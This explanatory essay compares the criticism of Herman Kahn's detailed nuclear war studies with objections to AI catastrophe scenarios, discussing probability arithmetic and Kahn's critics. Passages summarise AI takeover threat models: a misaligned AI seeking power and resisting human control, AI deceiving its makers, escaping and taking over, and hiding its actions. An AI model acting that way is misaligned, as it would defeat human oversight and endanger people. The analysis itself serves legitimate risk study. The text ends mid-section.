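# Backlash against detailed catastrophe narratives, from Herman Kahn's nuclear war studies to AI doom

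## What a concrete catastrophe narrative is and what its critics object to

A concrete catastrophe narrative describes a disaster in particulars, such as the steps that lead to it, the people or machines involved, dates, or the number of dead. A general warning leaves these out. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence warning about artificial intelligence (AI). Brookings's *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes its opening as "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The warning does not explain how the extinction would come about.

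Authors who describe in detail how a catastrophe could happen have often been criticized for it. The best-known case is *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in which the American physicist Herman Kahn described how a war with hydrogen bombs might go and how a country might recover from it. Many readers were outraged that such a book existed, and critics complained that Kahn made the catastrophe sound survivable. Detailed accounts of AI catastrophe now meet some of the same objections, but their critics more often complain that they make catastrophe sound inevitable.

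### Nuclear war and superintelligence

The atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. Hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, get much of their energy from fusing light atoms, and people commonly measure their yields in megatons, or millions of tons of TNT. One American test in 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By the late 1950s the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs too, and neither side could count on stopping every bomber or missile. Both relied on deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening a response the attacker would not accept. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) distinguished three uses of deterrence: to prevent a direct attack on one's own country, to prevent very provocative acts short of that, and to make smaller aggressions unprofitable through limited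 countermeasures. A threat to start a nuclear war over an ally is hard to believe if the threatening country's own cities would be destroyed as a result. This is one reason Kahn cared so much about civil defence, meaning the shelters, evacuation plans and stockpiles intended to keep civilians alive in a war.

Kahn did this work at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute in California with close ties to the US Air Force. A writer in American Heritage describes a guard in the lobby, a top-secret section in the library and a basement room for war games. The same writer says that at the peak of the Cold War, most of the staff did little but think, talk and write about nuclear war.

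The fear about AI differs from the fear of nuclear weapons because an AI system can make plans. Superintelligence usually means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, and misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why the combination could be fatal. Almost any objective is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, so a capable planner with the wrong objective has a reason to gain power and to stop people from taking it back. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread. A misaligned system might harm people without hating them, simply because they threaten its plans or compete with it for resources. If it outdid them at science, hacking, persuasion and weapons design,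 it might succeed.

Other researchers dispute parts of this. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree that AI could be lethal without hostility, but they deny that every capable AI must seek power. They also distinguish human extinction from the collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human control. In their view, extinction needs a separate argument because people live in many different places and some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), thinks that current models fail in a milder way. Their failures are usually related to the task, such as cutting a corner or overshooting, and they generally don't pretend to work while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak grants that such scheming could still emerge in more capable systems.

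### Four forms of concrete narrative

Authors have told these catastrophes in four main forms, and each form commits them to something different.

A toy example is an imagined case with nearly everything removed except one mechanism. The most famous is the paperclip maximizer, an AI that destroys humanity as a side effect of making as many paperclips as possible. It shows that a harmless-sounding goal can have terrible consequences. Nobody who uses it is predicting a paperclip disaster, so most complaints that it is unrealistic don't weaken the argument.

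A number gives the size or likelihood of a catastrophe but not how it would happen. Nuclear planners used the megadeath, a unit of one million deaths. AI researchers use p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

A scenario is a step-by-step story of how events could unfold, and not necessarily a forecast. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, each generation of AI helps build the next until one deceives its makers. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a single AI, Sable, that escapes and takes over. Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the Sable story because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability. Readers can make this kind of comparison only when scenarios spell out their steps.

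Fictional films, such as *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) and *The Day After* (1983), are another form of catastrophe narrative. They add characters and settings, and their makers don't have to say how likely they think the events are.

Some works mix these forms. Carlsmith's report, for example, attaches numbers to a chain of steps but has no characters or plot. Authors also disagree about how much story the subject needs. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents examples in which all or almost all humans die. Critch and Tsimerman reason that large institutions need public support before they can take certain actions, and hope that showing the possibilities in public will help build it. Sienicki and Sienicki list the conditions under which things could go wrong and the barriers that would have to fail, rather than offering one detailed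 account of humanity's destruction. They argue that evidence for one step of a story is not evidence for the whole story.

### The objections that recur

Seven objections come up again and again, against nuclear and AI authors alike:

- The author is callous, because nobody with normal feelings could write so calmly about the deaths of millions.
- The precision is false, since no one can know the figures, dates or order of events, and exactness makes a guess look like a finding.
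- The story is implausible, either because it belongs in science fiction or because some step in it could not happen.
- Telling the story makes it likelier, for instance by making a war look winnable or a race look unavoidable.
- The story serves the teller's interests, whether these are book sales, research money or the reputation of a company's product.
- It distracts from harm that is already happening to people now.
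- It causes panic or despair, and so leaves its readers less able to do anything.

The charge of callousness is aimed at the author more than the text. Kahn's reputation for callousness was so strong that a writer in The New York Review of Books described his public image as "the monster of our nuclear nightmares" and professed surprise at meeting a cheerful, rather stout man. Proving that every step of a story is sound answers the charge of implausibility but not the charge of callousness. It also doesn't answer the charge of causing panic, since a true story can do that too.

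Implausibility is unusual among the seven objections because an author can test it by adding detail. Michael Vermeer describes one such test in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). It took place at RAND, where Kahn had worked. Vermeer's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer, an engineer and a mathematician tried to find one involving nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, and that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Engineered pandemics and the mass production of very strong greenhouse gases looked worse, and the team could not rule them out. Either route would be immensely hard. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control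 the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it, hide its actions, and then keep running without humans.

Writing out the steps they had doubted led the sceptics to call the idea difficult but not absurd. The exercise is limited because three people can only rule out methods they think of, and part of the worry about superintelligence is that it would think of others.

### Chains of steps and separate routes

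The charge of false precision has some mathematics behind it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the conjunction rule perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability. It states that two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which A happens, so adding B to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. (People often feel the opposite, as laboratory studies have found, and rate the fuller story as the likelier one.)

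Suppose that a catastrophe story has five necessary steps, and that each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of getting through two steps is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. After three it is 51%, after four 41%, and for the whole story

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. Every single step is a good bet, and yet the story as a whole is twice as likely to be false as true.

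Carlsmith did this calculation for the claim that misaligned, power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The six premises are, roughly, that people will be able to build the relevant systems (65%), that they will have strong incentives to do so (80%), that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (40%), that some deployed systems will seek power in very damaging ways (65%), that this power-seeking will grow until it disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%), and that the result will count as an existential catastrophe (95%). Each figure assumes the earlier premises are true, and multiplying them gives about 5%. Carlsmith warned against relying on this result, which ranged from about 1% to about 40% with low and high guesses for the premises. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10%.

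The instability comes from the multiplication. Small changes in the figure for each step, or in the number of steps, make a large difference at the end:

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |

Yudkowsky calls the abuse of this method the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky argues that people fail to imagine how different the world must be if the early stages have all gone through, forget other ways of reaching the outcome, and avoid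 saying 95% even when 95% is right. Anyone who lists enough stages can then make anything look improbable. Jeff Kaufman, whose own multi-stage estimate Yudkowsky had cited as an egregious case, replied that his probabilities were conditional all along and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair, since the multiplication is correct and the mistakes Yudkowsky describes lie in the numbers people put into it.

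A separate confusion, between the probability of a scenario and the probability of its outcome, matters more for judging stories. A scenario may include details that the disaster doesn't depend on, such as the company and year in which it begins. These details make the scenario less probable but not the disaster, which could begin elsewhere or later. The 33% above is the probability of one route to the outcome, so the outcome is more likely than that if there are other routes. Carlsmith's figure is likewise a lower bound, even for the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

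The arithmetic for several routes mirrors the arithmetic for several steps. Take five separate routes to the same catastrophe, each with only a 20% chance, and assume for the moment that they are independent. Each has an 80% chance of *not* happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, which is again about 33%, and so the chance that at least one happens is

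1 − 0.33 = 0.67

or about 67%. No single story among the five is likely, and the catastrophe is.

Independence is a big assumption, though. If the five routes are really one route described five ways, the total is still 20%. If all of them first require something that has a 50% chance, such as the building of a superintelligence, and each has a 20% chance after that, the total is about 34%, and adding more routes with the same requirement can't push it above 50%. Someone who slightly overestimates each route and keeps adding more will reach a frighteningly high total, just as a sceptic who keeps adding steps will reach a reassuringly low one. Some pessimists instead break survival into steps. If five things must go right for humanity, at 80% each, the chance of survival is 33% and the chance of catastrophe is 67%. The result can therefore depend as much on which outcome the author breaks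 down as on the evidence.

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) applied the several-routes view to AI. It described different ways a system might become dangerously capable, gain autonomy or turn against people, any one of which could lead to disaster. Barak adds a practical reason for considering several stories, since a measure against one can make another more likely. Restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted firms might prevent misuse by terrorists but also help a small group seize power.

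Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, it will be a "hot mess", with many causes and no single event to point to. That would be about the hardest outcome to write as a scenario. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out more generally in 1983 that people who judge probabilities by constructing scenarios will think an outcome at the end of a chain of likely steps is more likely than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways.

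## On Thermonuclear War: the outrage and Kahn's reply

*On Thermonuclear War* began as a lecture of about twelve hours, which Kahn gave over two days or more, without a text but with plenty of charts. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose history of the nuclear strategists is quoted at length in Wang's *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* (2014), writes that more than 5,000 people had heard the lecture by the time Princeton University Press published the book in 1960. The book ran to more than 600 pages and sold about 30,000 copies in hardcover. Kaplan describes it as sweeping and disorganised, as if someone had run a giant vacuum cleaner through RAND and published whatever it picked up.

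Few of the ideas were Kahn's alone. Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's history *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* (2005) places them in the RAND mainstream. Edmund Levin explains in his review of that history, *Nuclear Philosopher* (Washington Examiner, 2005), that Kahn's style set him apart. Kahn thought he could be funny about nuclear war, and he was now joking about it in front of the general public.

### Kahn's argument

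Kahn thought that someone might start a nuclear war, and that it would not necessarily kill nearly everyone. Many people in the 1950s believed that it would, and took some comfort from this because it seemed to follow that nobody would start one. In Kahn's view, the damage would depend on how the war began, whether the attacker aimed at air bases or cities, how soon the fighting stopped and what the victims had done to prepare. A writer for the Hoover Institution sums up the thesis as "disasters come in very different sizes". Kahn set out some of these sizes in tables, by number of dead.

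Kahn was just as specific about the preparations. He wanted people to have personal radiation meters because "if one man vomits, everybody vomits", and those who were merely frightened would think they had radiation sickness. Christianity Today's *How to Think the Unthinkable* (2005) describes his plan to grade contaminated food from A to E. Pregnant women and children would get grade A, which had the least radioactive strontium, and grade E would go to animals. People over forty could eat grade D because they would probably die of something else before the strontium gave them cancer. His civil defence programmes ranged from a $200 million "Cheap Starter Set" to a $20 billion "Luxurious" version, according to The American Conservative's *Clown Prince of Nuclear War*. Kahn concluded that, with adequate preparation, a war would not prevent "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors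 and their descendants".

This conclusion offended people, but Kahn's strategy depended on it. He described three types of deterrence. Type I requires only forces that can survive a direct attack and hit back, and Type III requires only limited countermeasures. Type II is meant to prevent an extreme provocation, such as an invasion of Western Europe, and it requires an American president to threaten nuclear war while American cities are still intact.

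Kahn used a scenario to show how hard that is. As The Harvard Crimson retold it in February 1961, the Soviet Union announces it will take over Western Europe at the rate of one country a month. The Soviets point out in a note that limited resistance would devastate the country where it took place, and that an all-out American strike would bring Soviet missiles down on American cities. They then give the president plenty of time to think. If the United States can't survive the Soviet reply, the president's only sensible course is to give in. In an article from the same lectures, Kahn compared this position to a nonaggression treaty with the Soviets, guaranteed by "almost 200,000,000 American hostages".

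In another passage that Wang reproduces, the critic Louis Menand writes that the readers who found Kahn pathologically insensitive missed this point. But if survival matters because it makes the threat believable, the policy is only as sound as the estimates of who would survive.

Kahn did not want a nuclear war. He argued that American forces should avoid looking trigger-happy or accident-prone, since a frightened enemy might strike first. The Crimson's reviewer counted at least fifteen concrete proposals for arms control, and Levin points out that Kahn was an early and persistent supporter of a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. That support is slightly at odds with his idea of a Type II threat, which included a believable capacity to strike first, though he treated that capacity as something to bargain with. Whether books and plans of this kind made war more likely is a separate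 question, which people disputed for decades.

### The attacks on Kahn himself

James R. Newman, a mathematician and an editor at Scientific American, wrote the most famous review, which the magazine published in 1961. "Is there really a Herman Kahn?" he asked. "It is hard to believe." Newman said that no one could write or think like this. He called the book "a moral tract on mass murder" that explained how to plan it, commit it, get away with it and justify it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) reports that he also accused Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality". Kahn, who weighed about 300 pounds, said he had gained another ten in response to the doubts about his existence.

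Dissent, a magazine of the American left, responded to the book with ridicule. Its review, *And Where Will I Get A Malted?*, opens with a comic tale instead of an argument about missiles or fallout. The tale is about a man who can fall asleep anywhere. He has slept through seven big fires. During an even bigger one, rescuers carry him out and put him down on the pavement, where he sleeps on for hours. At his own wedding, he nods off in the middle of the vows.

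Newman treats two objections as one, that Kahn wrote calmly about mass death and that he joked. Kaplan gives an example of the calm from Kahn's briefings. When a calculation showed that even an attack on purely military targets would kill two million people, Kahn said that *only* two million would die. As for the jokes, Kahn asked in discussing mutations after a war whether parents might not "learn to love two-headed children twice as much". His joking bothered colleagues who had no objection to his calm. Bernard Brodie, a fellow nuclear strategist at RAND, told him that "levity is never legitimate".

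Ghamari-Tabrizi thinks the harshest critics slandered Kahn. She compares their anger to the "decency crusades" of the same period, whose supporters claimed that comic books harmed young minds. The comparison has some merit, since in both cases people objected to the material's existence as much as to any particular claim in it. But Kahn, unlike the comic books, was recommending a defence policy, and some of his angry critics were aware of this.

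### The readers who admired it

The Crimson's reviewer predicted that anyone who finished the book would probably end up "damned mad", and that the direction of the anger would depend almost entirely on the reader's prior views. Praise for the book did not follow prior views in the same way. Hubert Humphrey, then a liberal senator, put an abridged version into the Congressional Record and called it an honour. Norman Thomas, who had run for president six times as a Socialist, thought Kahn deserved attention from people who, like himself, saw universal disarmament as the only real hope. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and disarmament campaigner, also respected Kahn, according to Christianity Today. The physicist Ralph Lapp classified Kahn as a "disarmamentor".

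The literary critic Norman Podhoretz, quoted in Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005), said he would sooner send a sceptic to Kahn than to the pacifists to convince him that the balance of terror offered no security. Kahn had described in detail how deterrence could fail, and a reader could accept all of this and still conclude that the remedy was to get rid of the bombs. Decades later the vice-chairman of British Pugwash, part of an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, wrote in Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth* (2005) that perhaps the world needed another Herman Kahn to shake its complacency.

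The Crimson's reviewer also liked Kahn's precision. Other strategists wrote of "alerting" the nuclear forces without saying what that involved. Kahn wrote of putting more bombers on alert, starting missile countdowns, sending decision makers to protected posts, checking communications and grounding commercial aircraft. A reader can ask how long each of these steps would take and how the Soviets would interpret it, which is hard to do when the only description is "alerting".

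### A physicist checks the reasoning

Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, reviewed the book for The Spectator. His *Agonising Misappraisal* (1961) begins by agreeing with Kahn that people refuse to think about unpleasant facts and that some of the popular reasoning about nuclear war was sloppy. Before 1939, experts had predicted that air raids far lighter than those that eventually came would break morale and make cities uninhabitable, but the cities of England and Germany survived. Peierls had picked up the book hoping to learn something, and he didn't object to its tone or its subject.

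He wrote that the calculations were no doubt correct, but he objected to their assumptions. One was that a Soviet attacker would rationally use his weapons on bomber and missile bases and not on cities. Another was that industrial output after the war would fall only in proportion to the factories destroyed. Kahn mentioned bottlenecks but didn't take them very seriously, although a surviving car plant is not much use if the only factory that makes its bearings has been destroyed. The calculations also assumed that the government would still work well enough to ration food, fuel and vehicles.

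An admission on page 92 staggered Peierls. The study had looked at radioactivity, physical destruction and casualties as if each occurred by itself. Kahn was fairly confident that the country could handle any one of them, but if they all happened together, he wrote, "one cannot help but have some doubts".

But they would all happen together. Fallout keeps repair crews indoors, so the power stays off and the fuel doesn't move. Without fuel, food doesn't reach the shelters, and hungry people leave them before the radiation has died down. A country that could cope with each of these separately might still not cope with a war. Peierls remarked that an ordinary person would naturally try to picture all the terrible things at once, whereas the experts looked at them one at a time because the combination was harder to put into numbers.

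Peierls also disputed Kahn's argument that a threat must be rational to carry out if the other side is to believe it. He replied that both sides already avoided the more provocative adventures because tension might get out of hand and end in war, even if the war would be crazy from any rational point of view. If uncertainty restrains people in this way, Type II deterrence needs a good deal less civil defence than Kahn supposed. That doesn't settle how far anyone should rely on such restraint, and Peierls himself ended by calling for disarmament.

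### "In Defense of Thinking"

Kahn answered his critics in "In Defense of Thinking," the opening chapter of his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (Kahn, 1962). He began with forced prostitution in Victorian England, which he said had lasted as long as it did partly because respectable people could not discuss it. He conceded that not thinking about something can be healthy, since everyone is going to die and life would be nearly impossible for people who dwelt on it. In his view, avoidance goes too far only when it brings the danger closer.

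Kahn said that much of the criticism concerned whether anyone should have written such a book, not whether he was right. He sorted these critics into three groups. The first believed that no one should think about these problems in a detailed and rational way. The second would allow such thinking only in secret, by the military or at least by the government. The third accepted that outsiders might have to do some of it but wanted the results kept from the public.

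Most of the chapter deals with the first objection. Kahn compared his critics to ancient kings who punished messengers for bringing bad news. The comparison works well enough against Newman, but not against Peierls, who doubted that the news was accurate. It is also a bit odd, because Kahn's news was good by the standards of 1960. He was telling Americans that most of them could survive the nuclear war they dreaded.

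Kahn argued that an analyst of war needs detachment, as a surgeon does. "One does not do research in a cathedral," he wrote. He pointed out that nobody reminds surgeons of the patient's humanity in the middle of an operation or shows them pictures of the patient's children, and nobody expects the captions in a surgical textbook to read "A particularly deplorable tumor". He also considered the analyst's private motives irrelevant, since a surgeon could be a repressed sadist and still do useful work.

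Kahn's reply seems right as a defence of calm prose. A book that expressed grief at every casualty estimate would be harder to read and no more humane. The argument about motives also holds up, since a bad man can be correct about fallout. But people trust surgeons partly because their patients have usually agreed to the operation and others have recorded the results of the procedure. Kahn had no recorded results from a nuclear war like the ones he described, and most of the people who would die in those wars, especially those in Russia, had not agreed to the risk.

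The comparison with surgery doesn't excuse the jokes, because surgical textbooks don't have any. Kahn defended them separately, later in the same book, in a passage reprinted in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts (Wohlstetter, 2010). He argued that jokes can make a point sharply, shake people out of conventional assumptions and keep an audience awake through a briefing that lasts up to three days. They also relieve the grimness, which he thought useful because "people in a state of horror are not good analysts". All of that may be true in a lecture room, but in print the jokes gave critics something to quote without having to read 600 pages.

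Kahn was tempted to reply to those who complained of icy rationality, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" The reply assumes that the cold calculation is accurate, but Peierls had accused Kahn of getting it wrong. Kahn wrote in this chapter that competent attacks on the analysts' methods were rare and mostly half-hearted, and that he would have expected critics to work harder on the obvious weaknesses, though Peierls had done so in April 1961.

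Some critics thought calculation useless in a field where the decision makers were irrational. Kahn answered that an engineer can design a rational safety system for an insane asylum by taking the inmates' irrationality into account. That works for an engineer who isn't an inmate, but the American planners and presidents Kahn was advising would be involved in any crisis themselves, and under stress they might be no saner than the Russians.

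Kahn was more tentative about secrecy, writing that he thought the objections were mistaken but did not know for sure. One objector had put to him the case of a parent in a burning building who can save only one of two children. The objector argued that the parent will decide on the spur of the moment, and that agonising beforehand, especially in front of the children, would only do harm. Kahn accepted that this might be true of the parent, but replied that a country is different because what it has built and thought through in advance determines which choices it will have. His reply is strong because a fire escape has to be built before the fire starts, and civil defence was meant to serve the same purpose in a war.

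Kahn's main argument was that the public in a democracy would directly or indirectly decide nuclear policy, so it needed to be informed. He quoted another author's maxim: "In a democracy, when experts disagree, laymen must resolve the disagreement." People outside the government might also have good ideas. Some weapons data had to stay secret, but published sources were often accurate enough to support a serious debate. If analysts met outrage whenever they spoke openly, he argued, they would retreat into private discussions, and the public would become more naive and easier to outrage.

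This reply is convincing against the second and third objections. RAND's analysts and the Air Force would have gone on discussing these wars whether or not Kahn published, and without the book fewer outsiders could have told them they were wrong. Peierls found the admission on page 92 because Kahn had published it. But the argument depends on laymen being able to tell which expert to believe, and the next serious critic thought Kahn had made that harder.

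### Green: numbers that no one could check

The political scientist Philip Green published a long attack on the academic strategists, *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, in *Dissent* in January 1964, and a book, *Deadly Logic*, in 1966. The essay took up the challenge that Kahn had said critics were avoiding. Green did not object to thinking about nuclear war, but he denied that Kahn had done it scientifically.

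Kahn's conclusions about survival relied on a 1958 RAND study of civil defence. Green pointed out that civil defence in a nuclear war had never existed, so there was nothing to observe. The study's results came from assumptions that Kahn and his colleagues had chosen about the size of the attack, the deaths, the genetic damage and the economy. Green wrote that with this sort of method "one can prove anything at all if one uses the right numbers". Scientists disagreed about the genetic effects, and Kahn didn't explain why he chose his figures. His estimates of the dead in a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million. Neither the study nor the book had the usual scholarly references, so another researcher couldn't repeat the work to check the results.

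Kahn had expected part of this criticism. In the preface to *On Thermonuclear War* he agreed that people were right to be suspicious of calculations, but said that arguments without numbers mislead people just as badly, and that numbers are the only accurate way to pass on even a hunch. He admitted that they might make his claims look very certain, and said he had taken care to use words like "could", "might" and "about". This is a fair defence of putting a figure on a guess, because a reader can dispute "about 20 million" but not "unacceptable losses". But it doesn't answer Green's question of why the figure should be 20 million and not 60 million.

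Reviewers of Ghamari-Tabrizi's history have repeated the argument. She concludes that it was folly to downplay the scientific uncertainties in the forecasts of survival. Levin calls this unfair, because Kahn wrote openly of "chilling uncertainties" and said no policymaker could comfortably go to war on the strength of his speculations. Kahn did admit his doubts in the book, more frankly than most experts would. But despite the doubts he expressed on page 92, he did not withdraw his prediction of normal and happy lives, on which the Type II argument depends.

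Green's objection to scenarios has held up better than the rest of his essay. He wrote that Kahn gave no reason to believe any of his scenarios was likely. According to Green, Kahn showed that all sorts of things could happen in a war, then concluded that the country must spend endless money and emotional energy preparing for all of them. In Levin's account, Kahn always said that scenarios were aids to imagination, not predictions, and he wrote in 1963 that the real danger lay in a "lack of imagination, rather than an excess of it". Both positions are reasonable until scenarios are used to justify spending. A scenario that is merely possible can justify a cheap precaution, as the $200 million starter set perhaps was. The $20 billion programme cost a hundred times as much, so it needed a much better reason to think the scenarios might happen.

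A reviewer in New Left Review made the point about cost more briefly, ironically accepting Kahn's thesis about civil defence on the grounds that a nuclear war on earth would have a very low casualty rate if everyone moved to the moon. The reviewer granted that a war confined to military targets was possible in theory and might do less damage than the Second World War, but thought Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions.

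Green was less fair about disarmament. He wrote that Kahn treated it with contempt and had not really considered it. But Kahn had rejected it on the grounds that a country could easily hide hundreds of bombs and would then have an enormous advantage if the agreement broke down. The passage is short and, as Peierls also noticed, comes early in the book, but the problem it describes is real.

Green's last worry, which bears on Kahn's case for democracy, was that strategists narrowed the public debate by presenting their political preferences as scientific findings, which made people who disagreed look biased or ignorant. He thought any competent intellectual could understand the basic questions of nuclear strategy once someone had posed them. Kahn's maxim about laymen therefore needs the condition that they can resolve a disagreement between experts only if the experts show how they reached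 their figures.

### Rapoport: strategy against conscience

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist at the University of Michigan, knew game theory far better than most people who invoked it. His *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) first critiques theories of rational decision, then discusses the hazards of strategic thinking, and ends with a plea for understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found it broader and more strongly felt than his technical books.

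The standard theory tells a decision maker to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each policy and choose the policy with the best total. Rapoport argued that for nuclear war neither ingredient exists. An insurer can work out the probability of a house fire because there have been a great many house fires. Nobody has a record of thermonuclear wars. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a firm policy carries some probability *p* of a war that would cost 100 units, while a conciliatory policy costs 1 unit for certain. The firm policy is better if

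100 × *p* < 1

that is, if the chance of war is below 1%. A strategist who puts it at half a per cent will recommend firmness, and one who says 2% will recommend conciliation. No evidence could have told them which of them was right. The units are no better, since someone first had to decide how many lost cities equal one lost ally.

Rapoport also emphasized the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if both disarm and 1 point if both arm, but if only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country scores higher by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and get 1 point instead of 3. A planner who asks only what is best for one side, given what the enemy may do, can reason correctly and still help bring about the worse result.

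Rapoport did not think strategists could fix this by also weighing moral considerations. Strategists take a country's aims as given and treat the opponent as an obstacle to them, while a person guided by conscience asks whether some things may be done at all. He thought these ways of thinking were incompatible, and that someone trained in strategy gradually loses the ability to ask questions of conscience.

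Rapoport's objection is another charge of callousness, but it would stand even if Kahn had been kind and had written with sorrow instead of jokes. The surgeon comparison doesn't answer it either, because a surgeon's detachment comes after someone has decided that the operation is right.

Kahn had given an answer before Rapoport wrote. He argued that the bombs existed and most people were unwilling to accept either one-sided disarmament or a preventive war, so somebody had to decide what to do with the weapons in the meantime. A government still faces the risk of war even if it refuses to estimate that risk. Rapoport's doubts about probability also don't undermine the simpler parts of Kahn's programme, because a shelter may save the family inside it whether or not anyone can calculate the chance of war.

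Kahn largely left unanswered whether it could be right to kill tens of millions of Soviet civilians. In a 1962 chapter, he wrote that human and moral factors "must never be missing" from policy or public discussion, but he didn't address that question there. He touched on it in *On Thermonuclear War*, where he wrote that it might be all right to promise to destroy every Soviet citizen in retaliation for an attack, though he added in brackets that he personally thought this "far too destructive a proposal".

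## Kahn's casualty tables and the objection to counting the dead

On page 20 of *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn printed a short table titled "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States". It pairs numbers of American dead with the time the economy would need to recover:

| Dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
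| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Below the table, Kahn asked, "Will the survivors envy the dead?" He went on to answer no. The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so in the last row about 20 million survive, and rebuilding the economy takes them a century.

Kahn drew up the table partly to protest the way people talked about nuclear war. In *On Thermonuclear War*, he singled out a 1955 declaration in which 52 Nobel laureates warned that nations must renounce force or "cease to exist". He objected that this left out the degree of damage, and he thought people who kept repeating phrases like "mutual annihilation" and "end of history" would come to believe them. Kahn (1959), in *How Many Can Be Saved*, had already called thermonuclear war "a limited catastrophe" whose limits might depend sharply on what a country did beforehand. The table set out possible sizes for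 that catastrophe.

### Where the recovery times came from

The left-hand column simply lists possible outcomes, but Kahn had to argue for the right-hand one, and he took much of that argument from the civil defence study he had led at RAND. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) covered economic recuperation as well as shelters and long-term fallout. Kahn simplified the economics by dividing the United States into an "A country", the fifty or so largest metropolitan areas, and a "B country", everything else. He argued that the B country could survive the loss of the A country and had the resources and skills to rebuild it in about ten years. He also had a precedent in the Soviet Union's recovery from the Second World War, which appears in John Wohlstetter's collection of extracts. The Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth, and the Germans overran an area with 40% of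 its people and industry, yet it rebuilt in six years.

The figures look much rougher than this. The recovery times are round numbers of years (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100). Dividing the years by the millions of dead gives between 0.4 and 0.63 in every row, so the whole table comes close to a single rule that each million dead adds about half a year to recovery. That is fine for an illustration, but the rule has no point beyond which a country cannot recover. It implies that a country that has lost eight-ninths of its people recovers in much the same way as one that has lost a ninetieth, only more slowly.

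Peierls had already explained that there might be a breaking point because shortages of fuel, food and labour make one another worse. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, was far less willing than Kahn to estimate how many years recovery would take. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) it concluded that the speed of recovery, and even whether a genuine recovery was possible, seemed to be "beyond calculation", partly because the effects of an attack would depend on the season. Fallout can kill young plants, and just before the harvest it would probably make the crop unsafe to bring in. A January attack would do less direct harm to farming but might kill more people, both from cold and from radiation, since frozen soil is hard to pile up as shielding.

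The office also thought recovery would depend on whether the survivors could organise themselves, which a count of the dead can't show. *The Effects of Nuclear War* does support Kahn on one point. It accepts that a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances, so the bottom row of the table isn't absurd.

Mitchell (1960) covered ecology separately for RAND in *Ecological problems and postwar recuperation*, which added 35 pages to the civil defence study. The table also omits the climate cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, an effect that scientists worked out only in the 1980s. Optimism persisted at RAND, where Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected a period of privation but held that the historical record did not justify pessimism about ultimate recovery. That record is a weak guide, because the countries that rebuilt after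 1945 had not been hit by hundreds of hydrogen bombs in a day, and many had help from a rich, intact country. A later Cato Institute paper criticized strategists for still not properly evaluating what a nuclear war would do to a complex industrial society.

### Twenty million dead or forty million

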